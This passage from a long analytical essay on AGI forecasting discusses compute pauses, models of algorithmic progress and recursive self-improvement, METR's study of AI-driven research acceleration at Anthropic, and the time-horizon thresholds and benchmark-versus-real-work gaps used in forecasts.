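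The August pauses seem to have had little effect on the longer trend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available for outside testing by 17 November. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the same quarter as the pauses. Companies kept buying chips while they held back training, so they could resume with more computing power than they had when they stopped.

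Forecasters should model a pause differently from a lasting slowdown. Suppose a goal is eight years away with compute growing 5x a year. A single six-month pause would delay it by at most six months. A rule that permanently lowered growth to 4x a year would delay it by 1.3 years, and by more if the goal were further away. The pauses of 2026 were temporary. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, which could lead to a lasting slowdown. But President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

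OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that less capable agents could not have caused. If more capable AI leads to more serious incidents, pauses may become longer and more frequent as AI approaches the forecast capability. A forecaster who assumes that AI's growing abilities will speed up research, but that companies and governments will never react to them, needs to justify treating these similar feedbacks differently. Reactions could also speed up development, since a government that feared losing a race might fund a crash programme.

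Forecasters who can't predict the politics can still state their political assumption and estimate its probability. If the chance of AGI by some date is 60% without a deliberate slowdown and 20% with one, and a slowdown has a 25% chance, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. A reader who disagrees about how likely a slowdown is can then change that probability and keep the rest of the forecast.

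## Algorithmic progress and the speed-up from AI doing research

Better algorithms could help offset a slowdown in compute growth, but how much depends on what drives algorithmic progress. Some forecasters assume a constant yearly rate of progress, some tie the rate to growth in compute, and others let it rise as AI does more of the research. All three assumptions fit a period in which compute and research staff grow steadily, so past data are little help in choosing between them. Their forecasts diverge once compute growth slows or AI starts doing much of the research.

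### A constant rate

The simplest approach is to assume that efficiency improves by the same factor every year. Cotra's model did this, but its rate proved too low. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves every eight months. For AI tasks in general, it puts the halving time at about a year. More recent estimates of the rate of progress are mostly higher, and they differ so much that the choice of estimate can move a forecast by years.

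| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE*, AI tasks in general | 2x | 10.0 |
| *GATE*, language models | 2.8x | 6.6 |
| Crox's comparison, and Epoch AI's working assumption | 3x | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6x | 3.9 |
| MIRI, catching up with existing models | 16x to 60x | 2.5 to 1.7 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figures are for a developer who is catching up, who can copy published methods or train a small model on a large one's answers. Neither helps to build a model better than any that exists, so a forecaster who multiplied 60x by the growth in training compute would greatly overstate progress at the frontier.

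Algorithms matter more relative to hardware than they used to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a study of six older fields, including chess programs and factorising numbers, which found that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. Epoch AI's figures of 3x a year for algorithms and 1.49x a year for hardware performance per dollar imply that algorithms now contribute nearly three times as much as cheaper hardware, on a logarithmic scale.

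### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some innovations save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a huge one. They measured the saving as the extra compute an older method would need to match a newer one. This finding gives reason to doubt the assumption of a constant rate of algorithmic progress, under which algorithms would keep improving even if compute stopped growing.

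Two of these innovations account for 88% of the estimated gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions may therefore have come from a few whose benefits grew as developers bought more chips.

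If the efficiency gain from a new method grows with scale, a forecast that assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress will be too high when compute growth slows. Suppose a new method with F operations matches an old one with F × (F/F₀)^p operations, where F₀ is the scale at which the two are equally good. If compute grows 5x a year and p is 0.68, the measured efficiency gain grows by 5^0.68, or 3x a year, even if nobody invents another method. If compute growth then falls to 2.5x a year, the efficiency gain grows by only 1.9x. Effective compute, the product of the two, grows 4.7x a year, but a forecaster who assumed a constant 3x for algorithms would have predicted 7.5x. A 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would take 6.0 years instead of the predicted 4.6.

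The estimate is partly an extrapolation from small experiments to larger runs, and it covers innovations up to 2023, before reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues say only that compute "may" explain most algorithmic progress. They also show that progress can look unlimited or absent depending on which older algorithm is used for comparison, which helps explain the wide range of estimates in the table.

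*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws out the consequence for automated research with an extreme case, in which capability C depends on training compute T and algorithm quality A:

C = T × min(A, T)

With T at 100 and A at 50, capability is 5,000. If AI researchers suddenly made the algorithms 20 times better, capability would only double, to 10,000, because the rest of the improvement would be useful only with more training compute. The same work includes a more hopeful explanation of the evidence. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute became scarce, they could look for methods that help at a fixed scale, and past data wouldn't show how many of those exist.

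Whitfill and his co-authors tied algorithmic progress to compute for another reason: researchers need chips to run experiments. With either link, a slowdown in compute growth slows AI capability progress both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress.

### When AI does the research

The third treatment makes algorithmic progress depend on research effort, part of which AI supplies. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use a standard equation from growth economics:

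dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the research effort. λ measures how much more progress extra effort buys, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the rate of growth:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

When people do all the research, E grows as companies hire. If E grows at a steady rate n, software eventually grows at a steady rate of (λ/β) × n. A constant rate of algorithmic progress thus depends on a research workforce that keeps growing exponentially, but forecasters who assume the constant rate rarely mention this.

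Suppose instead that AI does all the research and that research effort is proportional to software quality. Each time A doubles, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Doubling times shrink only if λ is larger than β, as this example with a first doubling of 4.5 months shows.

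| λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 24% shorter | 18 months |
| 1.40 | 1.40 | the same | 45 months |
| 1.40 | 1.60 | 15% longer | 91 months |

The first row uses central estimates from earlier work by Chan and colleagues. With those values, the formula reaches infinity after 19 months, which they interpret as the point where the model stops working. In the last row, AI does all the research and improves itself continually, yet progress slows down. A feedback loop is therefore not enough for an explosion, and forecasters who argue from the loop alone omit the most important step, which is to show that the loop is strong enough to make progress accelerate.

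Economists and AI researchers estimate λ and β from past research, almost all of it done by people. The acceleration depends on the difference between the two, which is only 0.39, so a modest error in either estimate can remove it. Li and colleagues show that if λ might be only just above β, the average wait for an explosion is infinite, even assuming one eventually happens. This is because some possible waits are extremely long, but forecasters can still give a median.

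### What stops the feedback

Effort stops keeping pace with software quality if people still have to do part of the work. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the limit. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as people, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If AI can do 80% of research work (f) and does it 10 times as fast as people (s), research as a whole goes 3.6 times as fast, and the 20% that people still do takes up 71% of the total time. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise the overall speed-up only to 5. For a speed-up of 20, an infinitely fast AI would have to do 95% of the work. A forecaster who expects large accelerations must therefore explain how AI will learn the last few tasks, such as choosing which experiments are worth running.

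A shortage of chips for experiments works differently, because it can stop an explosion even with full automation. Suppose effort combines AI labour and experimental compute X, with AI labour proportional to A:

E = A^a × X^(1−a)

The exponent a measures how much labour matters. If experimental compute, X, is fixed, software growth accelerates only when a × λ is greater than β. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, a has to exceed 0.72. If labour and compute mattered equally (a = 0.5), progress by AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would slow over time. If the stock kept growing, progress would settle into exponential growth at about 2.3 times the growth rate of experimental compute. Better algorithms can loosen this limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs.

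Li and colleagues prove that in their model any fixed delay for training each new model prevents software from reaching infinity on a finite date. With delay D, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of λ/β in every period of length D. At their illustrative values and a delay of three months, the logarithm grows 3.7-fold each year. Forecasters are right to object that the formula's singularity is impossible, but adding a delay to remove it still leaves growth far faster than exponential.

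### How early an observer could tell

At first, an accelerating loop looks much like steady growth. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an ideal observer would have to see before telling the two apart. This observer sees every improvement at the moment it happens, knows the initial rate, and knows exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next one if the loop were accelerating. The approximate number is

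n = (12 × z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5% risk of each kind of mistake, and ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the rate of improvement after each step. This rise equals (λ − β) × ln(1 + h), where h is the size of a step. Smaller steps give the observer more data for the same total progress. The table applies the formula to the values used above, with growth starting at a rate of one doubling every 4.5 months. Growth speeds up during the first doubling, so the explosion comes after an average of about 17 months.

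| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Software gain by then | Average time needed | Share of the time to the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 39% |
| 5% | 45 | 9-fold | 9.7 months | 58% |
| 10% | 29 | 16-fold | 11 months | 66% |

Even under ideal conditions, between a third and two-thirds of the time has passed before the observer can be reasonably sure. Outsiders do much worse, because they see only a few model releases and some published results, and don't know the initial rate.

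Knowing that growth is accelerating isn't enough to predict the date precisely either. In this model, uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks only in proportion to that time. The standard deviation stays at about 10% of the remaining time if each improvement raises software quality by 5%, and at 37% if each doubles it. Li and colleagues warn that their figures illustrate the mathematics and don't forecast AI development. Evidence from inside AI companies is therefore much more useful than release dates, since staff can see improvements and their causes as they happen.

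### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the closest outside look yet at this process. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings and terms of access in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR staff saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

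The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

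*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's best guess that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration, and converts this into a pace 1.7 times what it would be without AI. That matches taking 80% of a twofold acceleration on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. An AI share of 50% would give 1.4.

If the overall pace of progress doubled, algorithmic progress must have sped up by much more, because compute growth didn't accelerate. Suppose that AECI rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and that before October 2025 training compute grew 5x a year and algorithms improved 3x, or 15x in total. At 1.9 times that pace, effective compute would grow 15^1.9, or about 170x, a year. Compute still contributes a factor of 5, so algorithms would have to contribute a factor of about 34, which on a logarithmic scale is 3.2 times as fast as before.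 Either research at Anthropic has changed dramatically, or a point on AECI no longer corresponds to the same amount of effective compute.

METR's staff had similar doubts before they started. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, includes METR's explanation that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute meant that other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably fast. Most of the staff on the project now accept a doubling, though they still disagree.

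The interviews and staff surveys are consistent with the other evidence but add little to it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought in informal Slack polls, and because one person's speed-up isn't the same as the company's.

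In an earlier survey, the answers depended heavily on the wording. When METR (2026) asked people in May how AI had changed their work, the median answer was 3x for speed, but between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. The gain in value can be smaller than the gain in speed if, for instance, AI encourages people to take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR was sceptical of even the lower figures.

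Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would give other developers a roadmap.

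Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to models. METR also criticised Anthropic, saying that its public risk report of August understated the acceleration.

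METR had been less worried in the spring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and agreed that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk, although it found the report's evidence too weak to show this. It agreed partly because its own tests had shown that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key areas. METR's change of view by November makes it less likely that it simply found what it expected.

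### Baseline, index and unreleased models

The 1.9x is a ratio, so an unusually slow baseline would inflate it, and METR lists this among the reasons its estimate might be too high. METR's broader judgement compares October 2026 with the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, came out about 11 months into that period. Epoch AI had already found that progress across the industry sped up when reasoning models arrived, so the baseline may mix a slow period with a faster one.

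Suppose reasoning methods doubled Anthropic's pace from February 2025, a doubling being the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models. The average pace over the baseline period would then be 1.42 times the pace at its start. Growth at 1.9 times that average would be 1.35 times the pace Anthropic had already reached by the middle of 2025. Growth would still have accelerated, but the increase left to attribute to AI research assistants would be much smaller.

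AECI may also exaggerate general progress, because it concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Ramez Naam found a gap between benchmark results and OpenAI's internal record, which is a reason to take this concern seriously. But METR says that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7x, and adding newer unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9x. Mowshowitz says that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

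The unreleased models are worth including because they are the latest evidence and the ones doing the research, but the comparison is fair only if every model is dated the same way. If METR dated older models by their release, three months after training ended, and new ones by the end of training, a year on the chart would cover 15 months of work. A true ratio of about 1.5 would then appear as 1.9. Models finished within a few months of each other also share methods and data, so three of them are weaker evidence than three independent results.

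Catching up with rivals could also make one company's models improve faster without any acceleration at the frontier. This might explain part of Anthropic's progress in late 2025, but it explains less of the company's progress in 2026, because by May Claude Mythos Preview was at the limit of what METR could measure, and a company in the lead has no rivals to catch up with.

Spending is a more serious rival explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but labs also spend money on researchers, training tasks and chips for experiments. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about 10x a year, while OpenAI's grew 3x to 4x. Steady growth in spending, however fast, would poorly explain a change of pace, so a critic would need to show that research spending began growing faster around October 2025.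 METR saw relevant figures, including headcount, but readers of the public version can't use them to repeat the test.

These objections make an acceleration of 1.3x to 1.5x quite plausible, and METR's own range of 1.3x to 3x includes it. None of them makes it likely that Anthropic's progress hasn't sped up at all. The 80% attributed to AI is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because a chart of benchmark scores can't show what caused a change of pace.

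### The November revision

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. The new forecasts are for the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all think it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

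The revision depends mainly on the speed-up that AI already provides. In the December 2025 model, a smaller speed-up from early AI help was the largest reason for later dates. The new figure of 1.7x is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. METR's report gives no new estimate of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, or of how fast the chip supply will grow.

The uplift method from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extends the exponential growth of the extra speed, so the forecast date depends heavily on today's speed-up. A higher starting point requires fewer doublings, and each doubling saved brings the date forward by one doubling time.

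Respondents to METR's May survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The extra value therefore grew from 0.3 to 1.0, doubling about every seven months. If the overall research speed-up grew at that pace, METR's uncertainty would move a forecast by roughly the following amounts.

| Overall acceleration | Share due to AI | Speed-up from AI | Shift in the date |
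|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 80% | 1.7x | none |
| 2x | 50% | 1.4x | 6 months later |
| 1.3x | 80% | 1.2x | 12 months later |
| 3x | 80% | 2.4x | 6 months earlier |

Choosing a different value within METR's range could therefore move a forecast from 2027 to 2028. The survey respondents expected growth to slow, with a multiple of only 2.5 by March 2027, which would make all the shifts longer.

The new evidence is much less informative about whether the feedback will keep accelerating. In the equation for research progress, a sudden increase in effort immediately raises the growth rate, but the gain fades as ideas get harder to find. With λ at 1.40, raising effort to 2.3 times its previous level would temporarily make algorithmic progress 3.2 times as fast. Sustaining that pace would require effort to keep growing much faster than before. A rapid, one-time spread of AI assistants through a company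 could therefore produce the doubling that METR measured even if β is larger than λ. METR saw no sign of strong diminishing returns, but it had only a year of faster progress to examine.

Other forecasters changed their forecasts in the same direction, but by less. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He had expected a result like METR's and thinks that people who changed their forecasts a lot should have done so months earlier. Many had expected much less, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher at Redwood Research, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

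## Which level of capability counts as arrival

Faster research brings a forecast date forward only if the forecaster has specified how capable an AI must become. AI 2027's two main forecasters disagreed about this level by a factor of 80. If a time horizon grows exponentially, the time until arrival is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings remaining. Requiring twice as many doublings therefore delays arrival as much as halving the growth rate.

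### From six weeks to ten years

For a superhuman coder, Nikola Jurkovic required an 80% horizon of 1.5 months (about 250 working hours), while Eli Lifland required 10 years (about 20,000 working hours). Daniel Kokotajlo forecasts the automated coder, a somewhat easier target. In April 2026, he cut the horizon he required from three years to one.

The table starts from a four-hour horizon, which is where Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* places Claude Mythos Preview on METR's 80% chart. Four months is Kokotajlo's April estimate of the doubling time, and 6.5 months is METR's average since 2019.

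| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if T is 4 months | Wait if T is 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 6.0 | 2.0 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 year (Kokotajlo, from April 2026) | 9.0 | 3.0 years | 4.9 years |
| 3 years (Kokotajlo, before) | 10.6 | 3.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 12.3 | 4.1 years | 6.7 years |

At the faster rate, moving from Jurkovic's requirement to Lifland's delays the forecast arrival by 2.1 years, while keeping Jurkovic's requirement and switching to the slower rate delays it by only 1.2 years. The requirement matters much less on an accelerating curve, because the curve passes all four levels in quick succession.

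Lifland set his figure as high as ten years, titotal explains, to allow for the limits of METR's data. METR timed people who were new to its tasks, so a month on those tasks is worth less than a month of work by someone in their own job. Lifland wasn't claiming that a superhuman coder must handle projects lasting a decade. Jurkovic chose six weeks, and in describing the settings titotal notes only that he "keeps it lower". That figure would make sense to a forecaster who thinks that METR's tasks are close to real work, or that longer projects nearly always break down into shorter ones.

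*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6" as Kokotajlo's reason for cutting the requirement to a third. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, which is about six months at his new doubling time and less on his accelerating curve. He had also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of the horizons of new models, including Opus 4.6. Counting the same model twice is legitimate only if it was more useful than its measured horizon suggested, because the trend already includes that horizon. The update hints at this when it says that the practical usefulness of coding agents may have shifted even more than METR's measurements. But an impression of usefulness doesn't justify choosing a factor of three over two or ten.

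By August the forecasters were less sure that any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear which one would, or whether any does.

### Success half the time

A required time horizon means little without a success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview's result of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. He calls 50% an arbitrary level that doesn't address reliability at all. He notes that performance at 80% is much lower and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. He also rejects the claim that Mythos "broke" METR's chart, because the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if an AI has to succeed 80% or 95% of the time.

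METR's logistic curve gives a sense of how much the choice matters. Setting the probability of success to q and solving for the task length gives

horizon at success rate q = h × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β the slope, as before. With horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%, β is 1. The rest of the table follows if the curve keeps its shape.

| Success rate | Horizon | Delay at 4 months per doubling |
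|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | none |
| 80% | 4 hours | 8 months |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 13 months |
| 95% | 51 minutes | 17 months |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 27 months |

The case for 50% is mainly statistical. On a logistic curve, the information one attempt gives about the horizon is proportional to q × (1 − q), where q is the AI's chance of completing the task. This is 0.25 for a task the AI completes half the time and about 0.01 for one it completes 99% of the time, so a 99% horizon would need about 25 times as many attempts for the same precision. A 99% horizon would also depend heavily on mistakes in the tests. If 2% of the tasks have a faulty scoring program, no AI can reach 99%, however capable it is. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost the same pace, so a forecaster who only wants the growth rate loses little by using 50%.

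Suppose an AI succeeds at a task with probability q. A person needs time t to do the task and time c to check the AI's attempt, and does the task themselves if the attempt has failed. The expected time with AI is c + (1 − q) × t, which is less than t only if q is greater than c/t. An AI that succeeds half the time therefore saves time when checking takes less than half as long as doing the task. An automated coder replaces the people who would do that checking, so it must either fail rarely or catch its own mistakes. In a project with ten independent steps that must all succeed, a success rate of 80% per step gives an 11% chance of finishing, and 99% gives 90%. Marcus's objection is sound as a criticism of the threshold, but it is a much weaker criticism of the trend. A forecaster can take the growth rate from the 50% data and require a higher success rate for arrival.

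### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at the work their own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.

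OpenAI's November update to *Research acceleration* revised the method and extended the series. It reports that agents working on their own completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but only for one period.

Naam used these charts to estimate that 80% horizons on real work are 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He puts the benchmark-based estimates 33 and 41 times higher, which implies about 8.8 and 6.2 hours. Naam derived those two values from ECI scores, using the rule that five points correspond to one doubling; nobody measured them. If 50% horizons are four times as long as 80% horizons, 8.8 hours corresponds to about 35 hours at 50% success, more than twice the length at which METR's measurements stop being reliable.

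Some gap between benchmark and workplace performance is to be expected, because benchmark tasks are well defined and easy to check. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in a workplace, goals may change along the way and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is any good.

Naam's 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's own data would give. He adjusted it upwards because some failures aren't the AI's fault: researchers sometimes make ambiguous or impossible requests, and the tools that agents rely on sometimes break. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures of this kind. If a share u of tasks is impossible and the slope is 1, the 80% horizon becomes

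h × (0.2 − u) / 0.8

where h is now the 50% horizon on the tasks that can be done. With no impossible tasks, this is a quarter of h. At 10% it is an eighth, at 15% a sixteenth, and at 20% no AI could have an 80% horizon at all. Naam was right to adjust the figure, but the result depends on a share that is hard to observe. He says that the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

The two sets of task lengths may also not be directly comparable, because METR measures how long its tasks take newcomers. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates describe researchers who know the code, this difference could account for a factor of ten in the 33-fold gap, leaving a 3.3-fold gap. Using the 5-fold to 18-fold range from METR's own repositories would leave a gap of between 6.6-fold and 1.8-fold. Naam is correct that 33 is more than 10, but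 the remaining gap may not be much larger than METR's usual error of a factor of two.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they probably don't delegate work they expect an agent to fail at. The published rates may therefore overstate how well agents would do on all research tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably also inflates the rates, because vague tasks are the hardest to judge. Both biases would make the true gap larger than 33-fold, while the difference in how time is measured makes it smaller.

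### A constant gap or a growing one

If the gap stays at 33-fold, real work lags the benchmark trend by log₂ 33, or about five, doublings. At four months per doubling, that is 20 months. Using Google's 41-fold gap instead would add only about one month.

A growing gap lowers the growth rate itself. If the benchmark horizon doubles every T_b months and the gap doubles every T_g months, the doubling time T_r of the real-task horizon satisfies

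1 / T_r = 1 / T_b − 1 / T_g

If benchmark time horizons double every four months and the gap between benchmark and real-world horizons doubles every six, real-world horizons double only once a year. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied.

OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough test. Placing each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, the March success rates fit a logistic curve with a slope of 1.0 and a 50% horizon of 51 minutes. By October, a constant gap would have let that horizon grow 3.4-fold, and a gap doubling every six months would have held it to 1.5-fold. Keeping the slope at 1.0 gives these predictions:

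| Task length | March | October | Predicted with a constant gap | Predicted if the gap doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 50% | 31% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 33% | 18% |

The constant gap fits far better. A benchmark doubling time of four months is also about right for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, that is a doubling every 3.7 months.

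But Naam's claim concerns 80% success. The odds of success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, so a curve fitted to the October figures has a slope of only 0.66. This puts the 80% horizon much further below the 50% horizon.

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

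The gap is growing fast at 80% success, as Naam says, but slowly if at all at 50%. However, the 80% estimates extend a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, so a small error changes them greatly. If October's success rate on the longest tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes and its doubling time six months. Naam worked from OpenAI's month-by-month figures, so his reading deserves more weight than this fit. But it covers only four months, and a change in the requests could produce the same pattern. If the share of impossible requests rose from 10% to 15% as researchers delegated vaguer work, the 80% horizon would halve without the AI getting any worse.

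Changes in which tasks people delegate to agents could also have inflated the growth at 50%, as OpenAI warned in its November report. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for inference and serving (the systems that run finished models for users). If a workload consisted only of these two tasks and monitoring's share rose from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate would rise by about 22 points with no improvement in the agents, nearly as much as the whole rise on two-to-four-hour tasks.

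OpenAI's September report suggests that some of this happened. Between January and August, use of agents grew especially fast for monitoring and technical help, both of which have high success rates. But researchers also delegated more long and high-level tasks, which would lower the overall success rate. Without success rates for a fixed set of tasks, the net effect is unknown.

Starting from October 2026, the possible growth rates lead to very different dates. The target here is a horizon of 167 hours (a month of full-time work) at 80% success.

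| Assumption | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate, no gap | 8.8 hours | 4 months | early 2028 |
| Constant 33-fold gap | 16 minutes | 4 months | late 2029 |
| Growth at the 50% horizon's pace | 16 minutes | 5 months | 2030 |
| Growth at the 80% horizon's pace | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

On balance, the OpenAI series suggests that the gap is constant or growing slowly. The evidence for long tasks is inconsistent with a gap that doubles every six months, unless much of the rise comes from easier requests. The last row of the table relies on the least stable number in the calculation.

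### How the forecasters answer

The AI 2027 forecasters expected real work to lag behind METR's tasks and said so at the time, as Naam acknowledges. Lifland's requirement of 10 years already includes an allowance for it. Dividing each required horizon by 33 shows what it would mean in OpenAI's real tasks:

| Required METR horizon | Equivalent in OpenAI's tasks |
|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 7.6 hours |
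| 1 year (Kokotajlo, from April 2026) | 61 hours |
| 3 years (Kokotajlo, before) | 182 hours |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 606 hours |

Adding Naam's 20 months to Lifland's date would therefore count the same gap twice. The comparison is a much stronger objection to Jurkovic's figure, which corresponds to an AI that fails one in five of the tasks that fill a researcher's working day. It is also an objection to the change Kokotajlo made in April, when he lowered his requirement from the equivalent of a little over a month of real work to about a week and a half. That seems little for an AI meant to replace a company's entire coding staff.

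Setting a high threshold does not account for a growing gap between benchmarks and real work. If that gap widens steadily, the time horizon needed on METR's tasks rises every year, and a forecaster who fixes it at 10 years is wrongly treating it as constant.

The AI Futures Project's other answer is to rely less on horizons. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 came out before Naam's post, so it isn't a reply to him. It draws on METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic, which a gap in task lengths at OpenAI doesn't directly contradict. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI's.

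OpenAI's November report also includes a measure of coding agents' value that doesn't depend on task lengths. OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, agents multiply that output by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* uses the extreme case of this trade to define an automated coder, which a company would keep using to write software even if it had to lay off all its software engineers instead. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, and research teams include people who do more than write code. But the survey result shows that agents can be very valuable to researchers even with an 80% horizon of only 16 minutes, so a short horizon on real tasks doesn't prove that arrival is far off.

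Coding ability may also be the wrong threshold for a superhuman AI researcher, which would have to choose what to work on. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's specialists still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who worked on pre-training developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

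80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure this gap outside software include simulated vending-machine businesses, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

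## How forecasters justify choices the data cannot settle

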